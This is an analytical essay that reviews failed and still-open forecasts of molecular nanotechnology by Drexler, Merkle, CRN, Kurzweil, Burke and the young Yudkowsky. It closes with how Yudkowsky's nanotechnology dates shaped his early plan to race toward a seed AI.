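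In *Radical Abundance* (2013), Drexler wrote that progress had gone "surprisingly fast and far", and compared the coming change with the Industrial Revolution, but "unfolding at Internet speeds". The economist Robin Hanson quotes these passages in *My Critique Of Drexler*, on Overcoming Bias, and complains that much of Drexler's analysis seems to assume a sudden arrival, "perhaps soon". Hanson is right about the tone, but Drexler was describing how quickly the world would change once the technology existed, not when it would arrive, and the passages don't imply a particular year.

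### Merkle and the computer chip

Ralph Merkle, who ran a computational nanotechnology project at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, based his date on a trend. In 1993 he had already told a journalist that "real results" might come in about twenty years, or around 2013, if people made the right decisions (Platt 1993, in *Nanotech*). He recognised that the tools of the day were crude, and compared moving molecules with a scanning tunnelling microscope to building a wristwatch with a sharpened stick.

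Merkle's argument from computer hardware appears in *How long?* (2008), an unsigned blog copy of one of his texts. Computer makers had moved from relays to vacuum tubes to transistors to chips with ever more transistors, and each generation was smaller, cheaper and faster than the last. He concluded that people would "have to develop molecular manufacturing in the 2010 to 2020 time frame" to keep the improvement on schedule.

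A rough calculation shows how a trend can give a date. Take a chip feature one micrometre wide in 1990 and suppose that the width halves every four years. By 2020 it has halved seven and a half times:

1,000 nanometres ÷ 2<sup>7.5</sup> ≈ 5.5 nanometres.

That is about two dozen silicon atoms across, and the trend cannot continue much further without control over single atoms. Patrick Arnett of IBM had given a similar date in *Unbounding the Future*, saying that anyone who stayed on the curve would "end up at the atomic scale at 2020 or so".

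To get from there to assemblers, one must also assume that the industry will stay on the curve and that only molecular manufacturing could make parts so small. Even if both assumptions hold, the argument shows only that chipmakers would need the technology by 2020, not that anyone would have invented it by then. The chip industry could also find other ways to improve its products or fall behind schedule, and in either case 2020 would pass without an assembler.

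Merkle's first answer to "How long?" was "I don't know", which he called the scientifically correct answer. He called extrapolating past trends philosophically debatable and wrote that no law prevented the schedule from slipping. He thought it "much worse" that a trend makes it seem the technology will arrive whatever people do. He believed it needed a coordinated effort like the first moon landing, and would take much longer if people ignored it or hoped to stumble over it.

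Merkle distrusted his own extrapolation to 2010–2020, so it would be unfair to quote it as his firm prediction. But his warnings also make it very hard to prove him wrong. The trend would have seemed accurate if assemblers had arrived in 2015, and a defender can explain their absence by saying that nobody pursued them systematically. The forecast still gave readers a specific decade to remember, and Merkle's comment in 2009 that "the exponential trends continue to be exponential" suggests that the trend kept shaping his expectations.

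### Freitas, Hall and the roadmap

Merkle gave another estimate in 2004, in a survey he wrote with Robert Freitas. Freitas and Merkle called one to two decades "plausible" for developing an assembler, including the design and the first prototypes. That gives a range of 2014 to 2024, which has now passed. They added that most estimates ran from one to four decades, or as late as 2044, and that a minority of knowledgeable observers expected it to take longer. Compared with Merkle's 1993 remark, their own range started one year later and ended eleven years later.

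They also thought that a good design could shorten the wait, even if nobody could build it yet. In 1992, Drexler had recommended that researchers work backwards from a description of the finished machine to the tools that could build it, then to the tools that could build those tools, and so on until they reached something a laboratory could already do. Ordinary science tends to move forwards from whatever is interesting and fundable, so it may never reach that goal. Freitas and Merkle compared a detailed design to the last base camp below a summit, but warned readers that seeing the peak did not mean they were close to it.

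J. Storrs Hall wrote *Foresight — with Peripheral Vision* as a fundraising message to Foresight members, around the end of 2008 judging by the events he mentions. He focused on "autogeny", the ability of a technology to build or improve itself. A satellite navigation unit is useful but doesn't help anyone build the next AI, and an iPod doesn't help anyone build a machine that repairs cells. Hall went "out on a limb" and said he expected "the loop to close" in AI within the next decade and in nanotechnology in the decade after that.

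For nanotechnology this means roughly 2019 to 2028, so Hall's forecast is still open. It is also demanding, because productive machinery that reproduces itself belongs at level 4. Hall expected desktop fabricators to go through a decade of experiment in the 2010s, as personal computers had in the 1980s, and a "fairly straightforward path" to lead from them to nanofactories. Hobbyists did take up 3D printers in the 2010s, but these machines squeeze out or harden bulk material and have not led towards placing atoms. Nobody has reached level 3 yet, so his forecast will almost certainly fail unless something very surprising happens in the next two years.

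The field's most organised attempt at planning was the 198-page *Technology Roadmap for Productive Nanosystems* (2007). The Foresight Institute produced it with the American research organisation Battelle and the Waitt Family Foundation, to study how to get from existing nanotechnology to atomically precise manufacturing. Sun Microsystems helped to pay for it. Hall welcomed the roadmap, along with some grants for mechanosynthesis research, as a crack in the "glass ceiling" that had kept the original vision out of mainstream research.

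The roadmap's contributors also anticipated targeted cancer drugs, very efficient solar cells, dense computer memory and "smart" materials. Chemists and materials scientists can make all of these without an assembler, so progress on them is weak evidence for or against the forecasts in this section.

### The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology

CRN, founded in December 2002, made the most definite predictions. In August 2003 Phoenix wrote in a publication of the Federation of American Scientists that there was "very little doubt" that someone would develop molecular manufacturing within three decades (by 2033). The Kurzweil Library's summary of his article, *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), adds that he thought it might take as little as ten years (until 2013), because the technology was so useful and was becoming easier to develop.

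CRN's official position was more aggressive. Treder (2008) reports in *CRN at Five Years Old* that CRN originally said the technology "might become a reality by 2010", was likely to by 2015 and would "almost certainly" do so by 2020. This doesn't strictly contradict Phoenix's article, since someone who is almost sure of the technology by 2020 must be at least as sure of it by 2033. But a policymaker who read only CRN's statement would have expected to have much less time to prepare than one who read only Phoenix's article.

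The group held to these dates for several years. In 2005, in a post on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), it felt "safe in stating" that general-purpose molecular manufacturing was likely within ten years. It declined there to say when human-level AI might arrive, because it wasn't expert in that subject. In November 2006 it still gave the dates as "likely by 2015, and almost certainly by 2020". Mike Treder, who wrote for the group, thought it had "solid grounds" for them, but added that it "doesn't claim to predict the future". According to Treder, the group meant that nanofactories might not look or work as people expected, which doesn't make the dates any less firm. His own predictions would have done badly in the kind of public registry of predictions that he endorsed in the same piece.

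By early 2008 CRN had revised its forecast to say that molecular manufacturing "might" arrive by 2010 to 2015, "more plausibly" would by 2015 to 2020, and "almost certainly" would by 2020 to 2025. Treder described this as a shift of about five years. About five years had passed since the original statement, so the latest date in each range was as far away as the original date had been in 2003. For "almost certainly", that was 17 years in both cases.

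Treder gave no reason for moving the date back, and the developments he reported suggested an earlier date instead. He wrote that CRN had seen "remarkable progress" in the technologies that might lead to molecular manufacturing, and that it had apparently won the argument over whether such manufacturing was possible.

He was encouraged that mainstream scientists had, by his account, moved their forecasts from "never" to the end of the century, then to 2050 at the earliest, and finally to "perhaps around 2030 or so". He concluded that opinion was converging and uncertainty was disappearing, but he didn't name any of the scientists. Part of the gap had closed because CRN's own estimate had moved towards theirs. That shift is better read as a sign that the sceptics had been right about the timing.

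Treder acknowledged that without urgency, everything else CRN stood for might be "only of academic interest", at least for a long time. The group had based its appeals to policymakers and the public on the need for immediate action. An organisation in that position has a strong reason not to examine an early date too closely, though this doesn't prove that anyone distorted the forecasts.

CRN's two "almost certainly" forecasts are the clearest failures among the statements of Drexler and the groups around him. A forecast with "might" can hardly be wrong, and one with "likely" allows for some failures, but "almost certainly" does not. The first deadline passed at the end of 2020 and the revised one at the end of 2025, both without even a level 3 assembler.

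### Always about twenty years away?

Writing on the Foresight Institute website in 2018, James Lewis reviewed the record of these forecasts. Two new articles had just discussed a prediction by the British science historian James Burke that self-copying "nano-fabricators" would be common by 2042. Lewis recalled the planning dates Drexler gave in 1994, which Lewis considered about the clearest statement of the first decade, and observed that more than 23 years later there was "no sign that anyone is close to perfecting such a device". He asked whether the technology "always appears to be about 20 years in the future" and suggested that it might be time to look again at possible timelines.

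He put it as a question, which makes it a mild admission, but it came from the organisation that had done most to promote the idea. The forecasts partly fit the pattern he suspected. Merkle in 1993 and Drexler in 1995 both had about twenty years in mind. Freitas and Merkle in 2004, and Hall in 2008, gave ranges that ended at about twenty years. CRN, and Drexler in 1992, expected the technology sooner.

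However, Drexler himself seems to have kept roughly the same year in mind from 1994 to 1999 and then to have stopped naming one in public. The predicted date kept receding mainly because other people made new forecasts, usually for one or two decades ahead. The exception is CRN, which postponed its own date in print.

The institute has since described progress in terms that avoid the problem. Foresight Institute's *1989*, a retrospective on its first conference written about forty years into the project, says the world has caught up with "the first leg" of Drexler's vision. That is a fair description, since researchers can control single atoms and bonds but designed parts are still in dispute.

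## What did Kurzweil and other transhumanists predict?

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor known for early reading machines and speech recognition, brought the assembler to far more readers than Drexler's circle had reached. He also gave dates more readily, and expected the assembler around 2025. He described nanotechnology, genetics and artificial intelligence as three overlapping revolutions that would lead to a singularity in 2045, when machines would improve too fast for unaided human minds to follow.

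### Kurzweil's dates in three books

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains Kurzweil's first detailed timetable for nanotechnology. He predicted that by 2009 researchers would have demonstrated autonomous machines built atom by atom, with their own onboard computers, though the technique would not yet be practical. By 2019 such machines would be entering commercial use, particularly in manufacturing, and by 2049 food made by nanotechnology would be common.

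The forecasts for 2009 and 2019 both failed. A machine built atom by atom needs parts made that way, and in 2026 it is still debatable whether anyone has made even one such part. The DNA walkers of the 2000s could move, but their strands had drifted into place and they carried no computer. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil rated his own predictions for 2009 as 86 per cent accurate, though *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that some independent estimates were much lower.

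Kurzweil's best-known dates come from *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he wrote of "full-scale nanotechnology in the 2020s" and expected assemblers to help overcome poverty, pollution and disease in that decade. According to the Foresight Institute, he called 2025 the most likely year for advanced nanotechnology to appear and expected manufacturing based on it to be widely used by the late 2020s. *The slow road to digital matter*, British physicist Richard Jones's look back at the book after twenty years, also gives Kurzweil's date as about 2025.

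Kurzweil described a tabletop unit that could make computers, clothes and cooked meals for pennies per pound, and could copy itself unless its designers prevented it. Such a unit would be a level 4 assembler. No level 3 assembler existed by the end of 2025, so the forecast failed even on the most lenient reading.

Kurzweil also expected nanobots, robots about the size of a blood cell, to work inside the body. The Christian Science Monitor's *Progress at light speed* reported in 2005 that he thought they were possible within 25 years, or by about 2030. On a question-and-answer page for his book, he imagined them "deeply integrated in our bodies, our brains, and our environment". *Ray Kurzweil's Mind Boggling Predictions* (2016) reposted a 2015 list in which nanobots get rid of most diseases "by the 2020s".

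*The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) postpones nanobots in the brain by about five years. Prometheus Root's summary of the book, also titled *The Singularity Is Nearer*, gives the mid-2030s as the date for nanobots that connect the brain to AI on remote computers. The date for the singularity, which the nanobots were supposed to help bring about, remains 2045.

Other predictions in the 2024 book depend less on assemblers. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) reports that he expects 3D printing to end housing shortages by the late 2020s. Business Standard's review of the book, *Robots in your veins*, says he expects most consumer goods to become free during the 2030s. Cheap houses from large 3D printers would not fulfill the 2005 forecast, since the printers work with bulk material.

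| Made in | Forecast | Date | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | autonomous machines constructed atom by atom, as a demonstration | 2009 | missed |
| 1999 | such machines entering commercial use | 2019 | missed |
| 1999 | food made by nanotechnology is common | 2049 | open |
| 2005 | advanced nanotechnology appears | 2025 | missed |
| 2005 | nanotechnology-based manufacturing in wide use | late 2020s | open, but very unlikely |
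| 2005 | nanobots in the body | about 2030 | open |
| 2024 | nanobots connect brains to remote AI | mid-2030s | open; about five years later than in 2005 |

### From smaller chips to assemblers

Kurzweil based these dates on what he called the law of accelerating returns, the claim that information technologies improve exponentially. For nanotechnology, he measured progress by feature size, the smallest detail a manufacturing process can produce. He estimated that features shrink by roughly a factor of four per decade in each dimension. At that rate, most electronic and many mechanical technologies would have features under 100 nanometres by the 2020s.

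Merkle had used this method before him, drawing a date of 2010 to 2020 from the shrinking of computer parts. A similar 1993 passage in *Wired*, included in Elon University's database of early internet predictions, predicted that the trend would bring devices down to molecular size around 2015, and that "a million modern supercomputers could fit in your pocket".

The trouble starts with the threshold. A detail 100 nanometres wide is hundreds of atoms across, far too coarse for an assembler. Kurzweil pointed out himself that electronics had already passed 100 nanometres, though not in three dimensions. Chipmakers were then selling what they called 90-nanometre chips. If that label is taken at face value and the size shrinks fourfold per decade, then by 2025 it reaches

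90 nanometres ÷ 4<sup>2</sup> ≈ 5.6 nanometres,

which is still more than twenty atoms across. It doesn't get down to the width of one atom, about 0.2 nanometres, until around 2049. Kurzweil's own rate therefore gives a date for atomic precision a quarter of a century later than his date for the assembler.

Even a process that could draw lines one atom wide wouldn't be an assembler, because feature size describes the product, not the machine that makes it. Chipmakers have kept shrinking transistors since 2005, but they still use bulk technology, and the machines that print the finest patterns are now about the size of a bus.

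Applying the law to factories is also circular. Kurzweil wrote that manufacturing would "become governed by the law of accelerating returns" as a result of the nanotechnology revolution. On that view, products improve as fast as software once assemblers can build whatever a program describes. This could explain why progress would be quick after the first assembler, but it gives no basis for predicting when someone will build one.

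Kurzweil also argued that researchers had validated each aspect of Drexler's designs through simulations and working parts. His examples included a 78-atom motor, a carbon nanotube conveyor belt that moved indium particles, and a DNA robot with legs ten nanometres long. Chemists and physicists had built these devices by unrelated methods, and nobody knew how to combine them into one machine. Kurzweil acknowledged that no one had yet fully specified a design for an assembler. His date therefore left twenty years to design it, invent the chemistry, build the first one and turn it into a product.

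Progress in mechanosynthesis itself would be a better trend to extrapolate, but there is hardly any data. Oyabu and colleagues put back one silicon atom by mechanical force in 2003, and Cowie and colleagues placed 18 carbon atoms in one pattern in 2026. An exponential through those two points gives a doubling every five and a half years, and a part with a million atoms in about 2113. Two points can't support a forecast, and a single good invention could make this one badly wrong. But it is no more arbitrary than extrapolating from transistors, and it gives a date almost ninety years later.

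### Objections to the curves

Some of Kurzweil's readers saw the problem with his method early on. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson complained that Kurzweil saw exponential curves everywhere and expected them to continue "pretty much unabated" until they hit physical limits. Aaronson thought hard goals usually depend on easier questions that nobody can answer yet, so he distrusted any estimate of how long it would take to reach such a goal. In the comments, Eliezer Yudkowsky agreed that breakthroughs in basic research are very hard to time, but he was talking about AI and concluded that the breakthrough might also come soon.

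Michael Vassar, who later ran Yudkowsky's institute, defended nanotechnology in the same discussion. He called it "the culmination of precision machining", a craft that had improved for centuries and whose end Feynman could already see fifty years earlier. This is a better argument than the one from chips, because precision has a natural end point at the atom. But Eigler and Schweizer reached that point in 1989, and it did not bring the assembler because there was still no way to build with that precision.

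Jones had a more basic objection to the machines themselves. He had written an article against Kurzweil's nanotechnology for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008, and he discussed it with transhumanists on his blog under the title *Coming soon (or not)*. Jones argued that Drexler and Kurzweil's scaled-down mechanical engineering, with its gears, rotors and rigid arms, is the wrong model for a nanobot in the bloodstream. At that size, molecules constantly jostle the machine, surfaces stick together strongly, and water is effectively so thick that the machine stops moving almost as soon as it stops pushing. Cells exploit these conditions with soft molecules that assemble themselves and change shape.

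In his 2005 book, Kurzweil didn't reply to Jones, but he did answer parts of this argument. He wrote that parts made of diamond-like material or carbon nanotubes would be stiff enough to withstand the jostling. He also denied that engineers should copy biology, since evolution was limited to proteins and water. Birds fly, he noted, but nobody would use proteins to fly at hundreds of miles an hour. Aeroplanes do show that engineers can outdo nature with a different design, but stiffness doesn't stop surfaces from sticking or make water less viscous. Engineers would also need a way to make the stiff parts, which is what they wanted the assembler for.

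Michael Anissimov, a director of the World Transhumanist Association, gave a more practical answer in the blog discussion. He wrote that nobody planned to run assemblers inside the body, and that a nanofactory could make tougher medical robots in a vacuum at very low temperatures. If it also made solar cells and more factories with almost no labour, he argued, it would pay for its own cooling. Looking back in 2025, Jones still thought that biology supported his side, because the particles that carry messenger RNA in the Moderna and BioNTech vaccines assemble themselves, as cell membranes do.

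In 2008, Jones told Anissimov that the medical robots would depend on the same mechanical principles as the assemblers, and that cooling would help less than one might expect. Thermal vibration shrinks only with the square root of the temperature, so cooling from 300 kelvin (room temperature) to liquid nitrogen at 77 kelvin reduces it by a factor of √(300 ÷ 77), or about two. The evidence so far favors Jones's side. The carbon structures of 2026 needed a temperature of 4 kelvin, and nothing like a mechanical nanobot exists. But Anissimov's nanofactory remains untested, because no one has been able to build one at any temperature.

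### What other transhumanists expected

Transhumanists as a group did not share Kurzweil's dates. Anissimov wrote in that discussion that most self-described singularitarians rejected many of Kurzweil's ideas, and that certainty about molecular nanotechnology was "overconfident", although he thought the technology would probably come eventually. Another commenter objected to Kurzweil's confidence about the order in which technologies would arrive, and recommended the *Transhumanist FAQ* as a more typical statement of the movement's views. Jones replied that critics could hardly be blamed for answering the movement's most prominent spokesman.

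The Extropians, a transhumanist group that began in California in the late 1980s, had argued about these dates on their email list well before Kurzweil's 2005 book. In October 1998 one member wrote that the people who knew most about nanotechnology predicted the shortest wait. He cited Zyvex, which claimed on its website that it would have an assembler in five to ten years, or between 2003 and 2008. More than twenty years later, Zyvex Labs was still working to speed up a tool that removes hydrogen atoms from silicon.

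In his reply, Linksvayer (1998) joked that if nanotechnology was anything like software, it would be 90 per cent finished in ten years, "and the other 90% will take 90 years". He also looked up the two claims about nanotechnology on an online prediction market, both with a deadline of 2000. They had last traded at 12 and 5, where 100 means certainty. The low prices show that enthusiasts were willing to bet against a very early date, but not what the traders expected by 2010.

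The list also carried forecasts from outside the movement. In *Nanotechnology predictions in Byte magazine* (1996), Gregory Sullivan reported that three of eight panelists had mentioned nanotechnology. One of them, Netscape co-founder Marc Andreessen, expected Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of elements on a chip) to hold through 2020 and then give way to a sudden jump.

Three days later, Sullivan warned about this kind of reasoning in *Naive extrapolation* (1996). He pointed out that even Moore's law was originally a doubling every 12 months, while people by then quoted 18. A millionfold improvement takes 20 doublings, which is 20 years at the first rate and 30 at the second, so someone can choose the right trend and still be wrong by a decade.

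Cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, depended on the same technology but much less on when it arrived. Drexler discussed revival in *Engines of Creation*, and Merkle argued in the 1990s that molecular machines could repair a frozen brain. Chemical change almost stops in liquid nitrogen at –196 °C, so a patient revived in 2100 instead of 2015 would be no worse off physically, as long as someone kept paying for the nitrogen. An early date matters far more to people who hope never to need freezing. Kurzweil was born in 1948 and would be 97 in 2045. According to Aaronson, he takes hundreds of supplements a day to live long enough for the singularity. His personal stake is a reason to check the argument closely, though it doesn't make the forecast wrong.

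### A nanofabricator for everyone by 2042

James Burke, whose forecast prompted Lewis's 2018 review, chose a later date. In a September 2013 essay for *Radio Times*, he imagined kits for a "nano-fabricator" being distributed worldwide from 2040. The Foresight Institute quotes his description of a machine that would turn dirt, air, water and some acetylene gas into anything its owner wanted, "virtually free". Each machine could also copy itself, so everyone would have one by 2042. By 2103, people would live in small self-sufficient communities with no need for government.

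The predicted two years between the first kits and universal ownership are more plausible than they sound. If the number of machines doubled 33 times, one machine would become about 8.6 billion, enough for everyone alive today. To do this in two years, each machine would have to copy itself about every 22 days. Raw materials, transport and governments might slow this down, but self-copying machines could still spread very fast.

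The hard part of Burke's forecast is having such a machine ready by 2040, a date he assumed without deriving it from any trend or list of engineering steps. He allowed 27 years, while Kurzweil allowed 20 in 2005. The longer wait is more cautious, but Burke also predicted a more capable machine, one that would work at home on dirt and air rather than in a factory on purified chemicals. His forecast requires level 4 and remains open for another 16 years.

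## What did early AI risk writers predict, and what did they build on it?

Kurzweil and Burke mostly looked forward to the assembler. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on AI risk, expected it sooner than they did and thought it would probably destroy the world. Between late 1998 and early 2000, when he was 19 or 20, he argued to his fellow Extropians that someone had to create a smarter-than-human AI before anyone built assemblers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Bill Joy soon wrote about the same danger, but drew different conclusions about what to do.

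### Yudkowsky's dates

Late in 1998 Yudkowsky told the Extropians' email list that his main reason for hurrying to build AI was "to beat the nanotechnologists". If nuclear war didn't kill everyone in 2000, he wrote, grey goo would do it "a few years later". Another member, Billy Brown, quoted these lines and disagreed with them.

In January 1999, someone on the list asked, for fun, how the next few major technologies might play out. In his reply, *Major Technologies*, Yudkowsky (1999) called nanotechnology a wild card that might "stay unplayed or enter the game at any time". He expected researchers at Zyvex or the Foresight Institute to publish their results naively, after which someone would reduce the Earth to grey goo. He listed grey goo and a nuclear war provoked by the threat of nanotechnology as the "most probable kill". He expected it all to be over, one way or the other, by 2025,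 and gave 2005 as the earliest year and 2040 as the latest.

By "all over", Yudkowsky meant that humanity would either have died out or reached the Singularity, the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. His 2025 date was therefore for one of these outcomes, not for the assembler. Neither had happened by then, but his outer limit leaves the forecast open until 2040.

Yudkowsky was more specific in March, when he gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less". Den Otter (1999) quoted and answered this passage in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*. Yudkowsky's most realistic date for nanowar (war fought with nanotechnology) was "before 2015", earlier than his date of 2020 for a seed AI (an AI designed to improve its own design until it exceeds human ability). His earliest dates were in the same order: nanowar might break out in 2003, and his own AI project might succeed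 in 2006.

Yudkowsky's 30 per cent is an estimate of humanity's chance of surviving all threats, and he did not break it down by cause. Some later retellings turn it into a 70 per cent chance that nanotechnology would kill everyone, which goes beyond what he wrote. Nor is it a probability of assemblers by a given year, since someone could reach the same figure while expecting them in 2010 or in 2060. But the nanowar date is a forecast of level 4 technology, and it was wrong.

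Yudkowsky published the essay *Staring into the Singularity* in 1996 and was still revising it in 1999, by which time it included his guess that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". Ben Garfinkel quotes the passage in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* to argue against deferring to Yudkowsky about AI. Yudkowsky based the date on a graph he remembered of the smallest pieces of material that people could manipulate, which he thought reached single atoms in about 2035. He then brought the date forward by 25 years because of more recent news, including IBM's xenon letters, probes that could form bonds between atoms, and "artificial atoms", which are tiny traps that hold electrons roughly as an atom does.

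The xenon letters and the bonds were real progress, but only at level 1. Artificial atoms are electronic devices and can't serve as parts for a molecular machine, although Yudkowsky called them the "surest sign" that nanotechnology was close. He seems to have assumed that once people could handle atoms, building with them would follow within about a decade.

He also argued from proteins. Laboratories could already make any DNA sequence, and cells could turn DNA into proteins. He wrote that if a time machine delivered 100 kilobytes of information from the future, it could specify a protein that would build a device and give people nanotechnology overnight. This explains why he expected the breakthrough to be sudden, but not why he expected it soon, since there are 2<sup>800,000</sup> possible files of that size and finding one that works can take a very long time.

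*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) contains his fullest forecast. He combined Drexler's estimate of 2015, from *Wired*, with other experts' guesses and adjusted for developments since 1995. He gave a 95 per cent chance of nanotechnology arriving between 2002 and 2020, a 65 per cent chance of it arriving between 2007 and 2015, and a median of 2012. He then moved the median to "2010, or earlier" because of reported breakthroughs and "announced massive investments". If he meant government nanotechnology programmes, little of that money went to molecular manufacturing.

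Yudkowsky's 95 per cent range, 2002 to 2020, left 5 per cent for all earlier and later years combined, so he gave the actual outcome, no assembler by the end of 2020, a chance of at most one in 20. He assumed that progress would continue at its current rate, with no breakthrough in AI or any other technology on his list. Even if the field then slowed down, someone claiming 95 per cent confidence should have allowed for that. Yudkowsky has since joked, in a dialogue about forecasting, that almost nobody attached probability distributions to such things in 1999, though he was one of the few who did so within a year of that date.

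| Written | Statement | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| late 1998 | grey goo a few years after 2000 | missed |
| January 1999 | extinction or Singularity by 2025 (2005 to 2040) | central date missed; range still open |
| March 1999 | nanowar before 2015, at the earliest in 2003 | missed |
| by 1999 | nanotechnology no later than 2010 | missed |
| 2000 | nanotechnology in 2002–2020 (95 per cent), median 2012, then 2010 or earlier | missed |
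| 2000 | AI needed by 2010, preferably 2005 | a deadline, not a forecast |

The last row is easy to misread because 2005 was a safety margin, like the ten-year figure Drexler gave in 1994. Elsewhere in the *Plan*, Yudkowsky wrote that the deadline looked increasingly like 2005, but he also thought that progress might be slower and that nobody could count on either date.

### How the date led to a plan

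Yudkowsky projected that, at the current rate of progress, nanotechnology would arrive in 2010 and AI in 2020. People whose intelligence had been enhanced by altering their brains in childhood might start contributing in 2030, and uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer, would arrive in 2040. Nanotechnology would come first unless someone intervened, but he thought AI could catch up because it was easy to invest in and relatively easy to accelerate. Uploading was three times as far behind nanotechnology as AI was, and harder to accelerate.

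Yudkowsky worried about AI arriving after nanotechnology because he thought people were virtually certain to misuse nanotechnology, and quickly. In *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading*, Yudkowsky (1999) predicted military "attack goo" three months after the first assembler and spaceships after six months. Shields against accidental grey goo would follow after a year, but there would never be a shield against the military kind. He expected a working lunar colony after two years and uploading after four.

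In *Re: Major Technologies*, Yudkowsky (1999) argued that deterrence would not help either. A country could develop nanotechnological weapons with less warning than nuclear ones, and would have a better chance of winning with a first strike and more to gain from it. Existing nuclear powers might foresee this and attack first. He expected the US government to confiscate an assembler if Zyvex built one, and thought the result would be a dictatorship or a nanowar.

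The timetable is more precise than his knowledge justified. In the *Plan*, months later, he admitted that he found it hard to picture the descent into chaos. He had found no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through, what it could do at each stage, or how long the software would take. Without such an account, "three months" for a weapon and "a year" for a shield are little more than guesses, and the conclusion that attackers would win depends heavily on the weapon coming before the shield.

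He did not try to stop nanotechnology, because he thought he could influence only the people he trusted most with it. He told the list in 1998 that slowing them down would just put the technology in Saddam Hussein's hands instead of Zyvex's. He did suggest precautions, such as making researchers work in threes and, less seriously, putting the equipment on the Moon next to a nuclear weapon.

The *Plan* proposed an open-source project that would grow into an industry, as the World Wide Web had, and produce a seed AI by 2010. Yudkowsky estimated that the work could begin with about $100,000, and thought an institute with $100 million to $1 billion might "even be able to beat the nanowar deadline". For comparison, he noted that the Foresight Institute had spent $404,000 in 1997. By his own figures, an organisation of the size he could realistically start would probably miss that deadline.

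The deadline also made him much less particular about which AI to build. Yudkowsky (1999), replying to den Otter under the same title, reasoned that an AI might turn out to be kind, while grey goo certainly would not. He concluded that people had a better chance with an AI built as fast as possible, "almost regardless" of how likely it was to be hostile. This follows if the alternative is near-certain death within about 15 years, but it is terrible advice if people would otherwise have several more decades of ordinary life.

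### If nanotechnology came first

The *Plan* included a fallback in case the AI was late. Yudkowsky by then considered nanowar far more likely and far deadlier than accidental grey goo. Under the fallback, humanity's first priority would be to get some people into survival stations, most likely in space, where they could live indefinitely and raise enough children to keep a culture going until one of their descendants eventually wrote an AI.

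He had dismissed den Otter's plan to escape to Mars as impractical, and thought that at most a colony in orbit might support itself with the help of nanotechnology. But on his August timetable, attack goo would come three months before the spaceships. He proposed designing the stations in advance so that whoever had the first assemblers could build them immediately, and suggested that the new institute might start by paying for a paper on the subject.

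Yudkowsky put more faith in designing a "brute-force" seed AI before assemblers arrived. It would be too demanding for the computers of 2000, but assemblers could make vastly faster ones, and the AI's speed might make up for its limited intelligence. He also wanted Zyvex to know who he was before its breakthrough. If the prospect of nanotechnology set off a nuclear war instead, he hoped to leave notes on AI somewhere they would survive, for use in the next attempt.

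### Was nanotechnology the reason for the Singularity Institute?

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (the institute's later name). Its stated mission was to create a friendly, self-improving AI. Within a year or so, its founders guessed that their AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". They needed it by then for it to arrive before nanotechnology, which is a reason to suspect that the deadline influenced their guess.

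As Garfinkel understands it, the nanotechnology forecast was a substantial part of the case for founding the institute. The *Plan* supports him. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that winning meant creating an AI and that to avoid losing, "we need to outrace nanotechnology". On 1 September 2000 he marked large parts of the document obsolete, citing new ideas about AI. He now thought a small private team might succeed without a whole industry, but he did not withdraw his dates for nanotechnology.

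Yudkowsky wanted to reach the Singularity quickly even before he feared nanotechnology. *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996), which announced *Staring into the Singularity* in November 1996, gave the interim meaning of life as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), he dates his first real worry about nanotechnology to 1997 or 1998, during an argument with people who thought that defence against it would be easy. He writes that he should have rethought everything then. Instead he decided to build AI at full speed to beat nanotechnology, "just like I'd been originally planning to do, but now, with a different reason".

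The 1996 announcement makes this confession credible. The forecast gave Yudkowsky a better argument for a plan he already had, one that could persuade people who did not share his enthusiasm. That also helps explain why he felt little need to check the forecast's date. If assemblers had not been expected until 2040, he would have had the same project but a much weaker case for rushing it.

He has since disowned his work from this period, telling readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as written by a different person who happened to have the same name. In the 2008 essay he regrets the decision to race. He doesn't discuss how far off his dates were.

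### Objections on the list

Brown made the best argument against the forecast itself. In 1998 he wrote that he had never found grey goo plausible, because even a fairly specialised assembler would have more components than a space shuttle. More ambitious products, such as "utility fog" (a swarm of tiny robots that link up to form objects), would have more distinct parts than all of civilisation did at the time. He thought the design work would be so great that progress would come in "baby steps", and no group would ever get far ahead of the others.

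If Brown was right, most of the plan fails. A single laboratory that suddenly gets assemblers can threaten everyone else, but one that is six months ahead in a long series of small improvements probably can't. Governments would also see the weapons coming and have time to work on defences.

The space shuttle comparison goes too far, since the shuttle had millions of parts and the minimal assembler in *Nanosystems* has about 100 moving parts. But Brown was right about the pace, since researchers in 2026 were still placing only a handful of carbon atoms. Nobody has got far enough for the complexity of a finished design to be the main obstacle, so progress has been slow for reasons he did not give.

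Brown (1999) also doubted that the world would end. In January 1999, he assured Yudkowsky that the Foresight Institute took grey goo seriously and had thought about how to prevent it. He argued that even a full nuclear war would only set industry back to its level before the Second World War for a couple of decades, and that the Singularity would still come. Yudkowsky replied that nanotechnology might then recover faster than the Internet, which would leave AI in a worse position the second time. Brown nevertheless asked where he could sign up for the AI project. Yudkowsky, who still had to gather resources, told him to wait a few years. He added that although he was "only 19", he could not take his time "because Zyvex won't wait".

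Den Otter thought that Yudkowsky overestimated the danger of nanotechnology, which was "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", and underestimated the danger of a superintelligence that could invent new ways to kill. He argued that people could trick, avoid or destroy goo, but not a mind far beyond their own. He wanted to delay the Singularity until he could become superintelligent himself, a plan that offered little to anyone else. His ranking of the two dangers, however, is close to the one that Yudkowsky later adopted.

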